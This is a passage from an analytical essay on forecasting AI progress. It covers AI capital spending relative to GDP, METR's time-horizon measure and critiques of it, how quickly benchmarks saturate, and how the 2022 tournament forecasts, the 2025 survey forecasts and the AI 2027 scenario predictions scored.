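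AI spending differs most from past booms in how long the assets last. Track and buried fibre last for decades, so when their first owners went bankrupt, others could buy them cheaply and wait for customers. A 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which about $5.6 billion is for computing equipment. If customers come four years late and the equipment lasts only four years, most of the money is lost, although the building and its power connection remain. An AI bust could therefore leave less behind than the railway or telecoms busts did. But companies that have to replace their chips every few years can also stop buying sooner, before they have built decades' worth of capacity that nobody needs.

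### What a share of GDP can bound

Measuring spending as a share of GDP is most useful for estimating how long fast growth can continue. The five companies' capital spending is set to grow by 93% between 2025 and 2026. If it grew at that rate for two more years while GDP grew by 5% a year, it would reach about 4.6% of GDP in 2027 and 8.4% in 2028. The 2028 share would exceed the peaks of both housing and the railways. So either growth slows sharply by about 2028 or AI becomes the largest private investment boom on record by any of these measures. The forecasts Slok cites are based on growth slowing, with spending at about 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029.

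The exact spending limit matters less to forecasts of compute than uncertainty about how much compute is needed. Raising spending from 2.5% of GDP to housing's 6.6% would multiply it by 2.6, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude. Even a mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War would add only about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Cotra's biological estimates of the compute needed span seventeen, from 10²⁴ FLOP for the unadjusted human lifetime to 10⁴¹ for evolution, so a forecaster who is unsure which of them is right gains little by refining the spending limit. The limit matters more for the growth rate, because once spending stops rising faster than GDP, the compute used in a single run can grow quickly only if chips get cheaper or developers devote a larger share of their total compute to that run.

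These comparisons don't show when an AI bust would come. Telecoms investment collapsed after peaking at around 1% of GDP, and housing investment after peaking at 6.6%. If booms ended at 1%, the AI boom would have been over by 2025, but if they ended at 6.6%, AI investment could more than double from its 2026 level first. Van Nieuwerburgh says the timing of large build-outs is very hard to predict. Even a correct prediction of a railway bust might not have helped investors much in estimating total investment. The panic of 1873 came only three years into the period he studied, and railway investment still averaged 2.2% of GDP until 1890.

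## Capability forecasts and how they scored

Forecasts of what AI systems can do can be scored much sooner than forecasts of an AI bust, which can't be scored until one happens, because researchers keep testing new models. Forecasters commonly measure AI systems against the time people take to do the same work. They also use the history of earlier benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to guess how long the next one will last.

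### Human working time as a yardstick

METR's time horizon puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. No single benchmark was both easy enough for 2019 models and hard enough for 2025 models, so METR combined three sets of tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The tasks take a person anywhere from a second to many hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

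METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and METR scores the attempts automatically and checks them for cheating.
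3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and s measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and s is 1. The model has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. If s were 0.5, its 50% horizon would still be two hours, but its 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes.

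The time-horizon measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is only loosely true. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at the time to be about two and a quarter hours, within that range. Something other than human working time must explain most of the difference between the tasks it always completed and those it always failed.

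Multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so some of the growth since 2023 came from this easier range. But horizons have kept doubling beyond 30 minutes, which suggests that the models' underlying ability has been growing faster in recent years.

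The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software tasks but only about two minutes on making coffee. METR's testers had never seen the software projects before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project may need much less time.

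Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the testers are a very small, biased sample, so the measure is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The objection is stronger against the horizons than against their growth rate. If every tester took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

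*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human completion times to see how errors in them would affect the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting testers' failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, METR may have given harder tasks to better testers, which would distort the doubling time too.

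### Why METR distrusts horizons above 16 hours

METR has few tasks long enough that the best models fail at them. In January, it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that this left METR with little basis for an upper limit on the model's ability. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

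Errors in the human times also bias the longest horizons upward. Suppose METR has labelled some tasks as eight hours when they really take two. A model that completes them appears able to do eight-hour work, so the fitted curve falls too slowly and crosses 50% at too long a task length. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

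Changing the tasks can change the trend as well. In the January update, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made progress since 2023 look faster. These are METR's doubling times, with the growth they imply:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 100-fold |
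| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 330-fold |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10-fold | 1,100-fold |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold | 5,000-fold |

The choice of trend affects a long forecast far more than errors in today's horizon do. If the doubling time is 131 days, a horizon that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about five months.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 ran into both problems. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra explains that she raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.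 She may well be right, but METR doesn't trust its own measurements of horizons as long as her median and 80th percentile.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) is an update METR published in November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but the different mix of tasks makes the new horizons harder to compare with the old ones.

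### How long a benchmark lasts

The other comparison is with how quickly models mastered earlier benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that people can solve but that AI systems mostly could not when it was released. The best score rose from about 4% in March 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in the 14 months to September 2026. However, Epoch AI corrected the FrontierMath problems during that period and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43, so part of the rise may come from removing problems that no model could have answered correctly.

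A forecaster who used these two benchmarks as a reference class would expect models to beat the next hard benchmark within about 16 months. With two successes in two cases, the prior that Freitas-Groff used for inventions gives an 83% chance of this, with a 95% interval from about 33% to almost 100%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the same generation of models beat both benchmarks.

The benchmarks in this reference class are also a selected sample. Designers of hard benchmarks look for questions that current models fail, so the first scores are low, and some of the early gains come from fixing particular blind spots. Once a benchmark is famous, developers have a reason to train for it. People also cite the benchmarks on which scores rose quickly, while those on which progress was slow or nobody reported it drop out of the class.

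A fairer class would consist of benchmarks that someone had listed before knowing the results. The website AI Digest did this at the end of 2024, when it asked people to forecast the best scores on several benchmarks a year later. To compare benchmarks with different starting points, we can assume that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rises steadily, and calculate how long a rise from 5% to 90% would take at the observed rate:

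| Benchmark | Period | Best score | Months from 5% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 5% to 97.6% | 11 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 to July 2026 | 4% to 92.5% | 14 |
| FrontierMath | 2025 | 2% to 40.7% | 18 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 2025 | 35% to 82% | 29 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 2025 | 24.5% to 72.6% | 29 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 2025 | 55% to 80.9% | 50 |

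The four benchmarks from the survey had a median lifetime of 29 months, at least twice as long as either of the two famous cases. The comparison is rough because progress may have been faster in 2026 than in 2025, and because SWE-bench Verified contained many faulty problems. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. That could explain why scores stalled in the low 80s. A benchmark's lifetime depends partly on defects like these, which are unrelated to AI.

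### The 2022 tournament

Several groups of forecasters now have scores. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. (The institute reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but another account reverses the numbers.) They answered up to 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

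By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
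| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. How badly they did depends on how closely the four results are related. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same advances in language models lie behind all four, so they amount to one large surprise for each group, or slightly more than one. If the four results always came together, the chance could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

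Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so this success doesn't show that the rules would have predicted the AI results.

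The institute also found correlations close to zero between the participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so nobody can use these scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI roughly every month. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was again substantially underestimating progress.

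### One-year forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey had 421 participants, most of whom came from its newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
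|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

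On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of a human expert. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The starting values for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were already out of date when many people answered, because OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on the first and 71.7% on the second.

Participants were worse at predicting the effects of AI than test scores. They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels, which had to reflect its models' capabilities. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting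 skill.

These medians look much better than the forecasts from 2022, but that doesn't show that the participants were better forecasters, because they had to look only one year ahead and already knew about the surprises of 2023 and 2024. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over programming, then AI research, and far surpass people by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) is the forecasters' own assessment of the scenario. It expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means exactly on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading AI company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about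 six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

Overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on the weights, because 7 of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project averaged by category instead, arguing that most of its uncertainty concerns what a given amount of compute can achieve. This argument is reasonable, but the group was grading its own predictions.

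Several predictions were too fast. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. AI's contribution to AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors had overestimated it at the start. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were on schedule by the central forecast of the authors' model (1.04) but well behind their published curve (0.66), because the curve was drawn incorrectly.

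A METR report from November 2026 may improve the scenario's grade. In the scenario, AI speeds up research on AI software 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's models' scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as several months ahead of the scenario.

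The matching figures are partly a coincidence, because METR's 1.9 covers everything that sped up Anthropic's progress. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If that means more than half of the extra 0.9, AI's own contribution is between about 1.45 and 1.9, which at best matches the forecast. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, which would make AI's contribution even smaller.

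In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from work inside the companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times too long. He adds that the task length at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than either forecast implied.

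OpenAI's data also support a less gloomy reading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can fit METR's curve to these figures, using the geometric middle of each range as the task length:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
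| Slope (s) | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. This is a crude fit to two points per month, and the 80% values are far below the lengths of the tasks used to estimate them. Still, someone can find either rapid progress or near-stagnation in the same data, depending on which success rate they choose.

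The levels remain far below METR's, partly because researchers who know their own code work faster than METR's testers. Success also depends on the type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch AI's staff. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index.

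### Did base rates cause the underestimates?

Superforecasters, who are known for starting from base rates, gave the AI results of 2022–2025 lower probabilities than the experts did. The experts knew more about AI, and that alone could explain the difference. Base rates may also have misled the superforecasters, for example if they reasoned that new technologies usually disappoint or that things usually stay roughly as they are.

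Superforecasters in the tournament were too optimistic about two climate technologies, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that a general belief that technology moves slowly held down their AI forecasts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts were even more optimistic about both.

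The best direct evidence comes from the reasons some participants in the AI Digest survey wrote down. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI thinks people failed to extrapolate the trend and relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard. They also expected companies to hide high scores that might alarm regulators. On biological weapons, many argued that models couldn't invent truly new threats, but overlooked how much models could help a beginner. These arguments are about the details of the case, which Kahneman calls the inside view.

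In the clearest appeal to a reference class, some participants predicted a score of about 90% on SWE-bench Verified because benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start climbing steeply. That forecast was too high, as the benchmark ended the year at 80.9%. ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 now belong to the same class of earlier benchmarks. Base rates can therefore make a forecast of AI progress too high or too low, depending on whether the reference class is past benchmarks or past predictions of revolutionary technology.

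Trend extrapolation could instead explain the better scores. On RE-Bench, where the result was 1.13, participants who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave hardly any reasons, and some of the highest forecasts exceeded the theoretical maximum of 1.82. But extrapolation failed on revenue. Many people assumed growth of two to three times a year, and part of their starting value was months out of date. Even from the correct starting value of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

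These results do not test base rates. Only a few dozen of the 421 participants explained their forecasts, and their stated reasons may have had little to do with how they reached their numbers. Nobody randomly assigned forecasters to methods, as Tetlock's team did with its training courses, so people who used trends may also have known more about the benchmarks. The outcomes of the AI questions were also mostly correlated, so a method that tends to predict fast progress would have scored well on nearly all of them in these years, whatever its merits. Separating skill from that tendency would also require questions from years when AI progress fell short of expectations.
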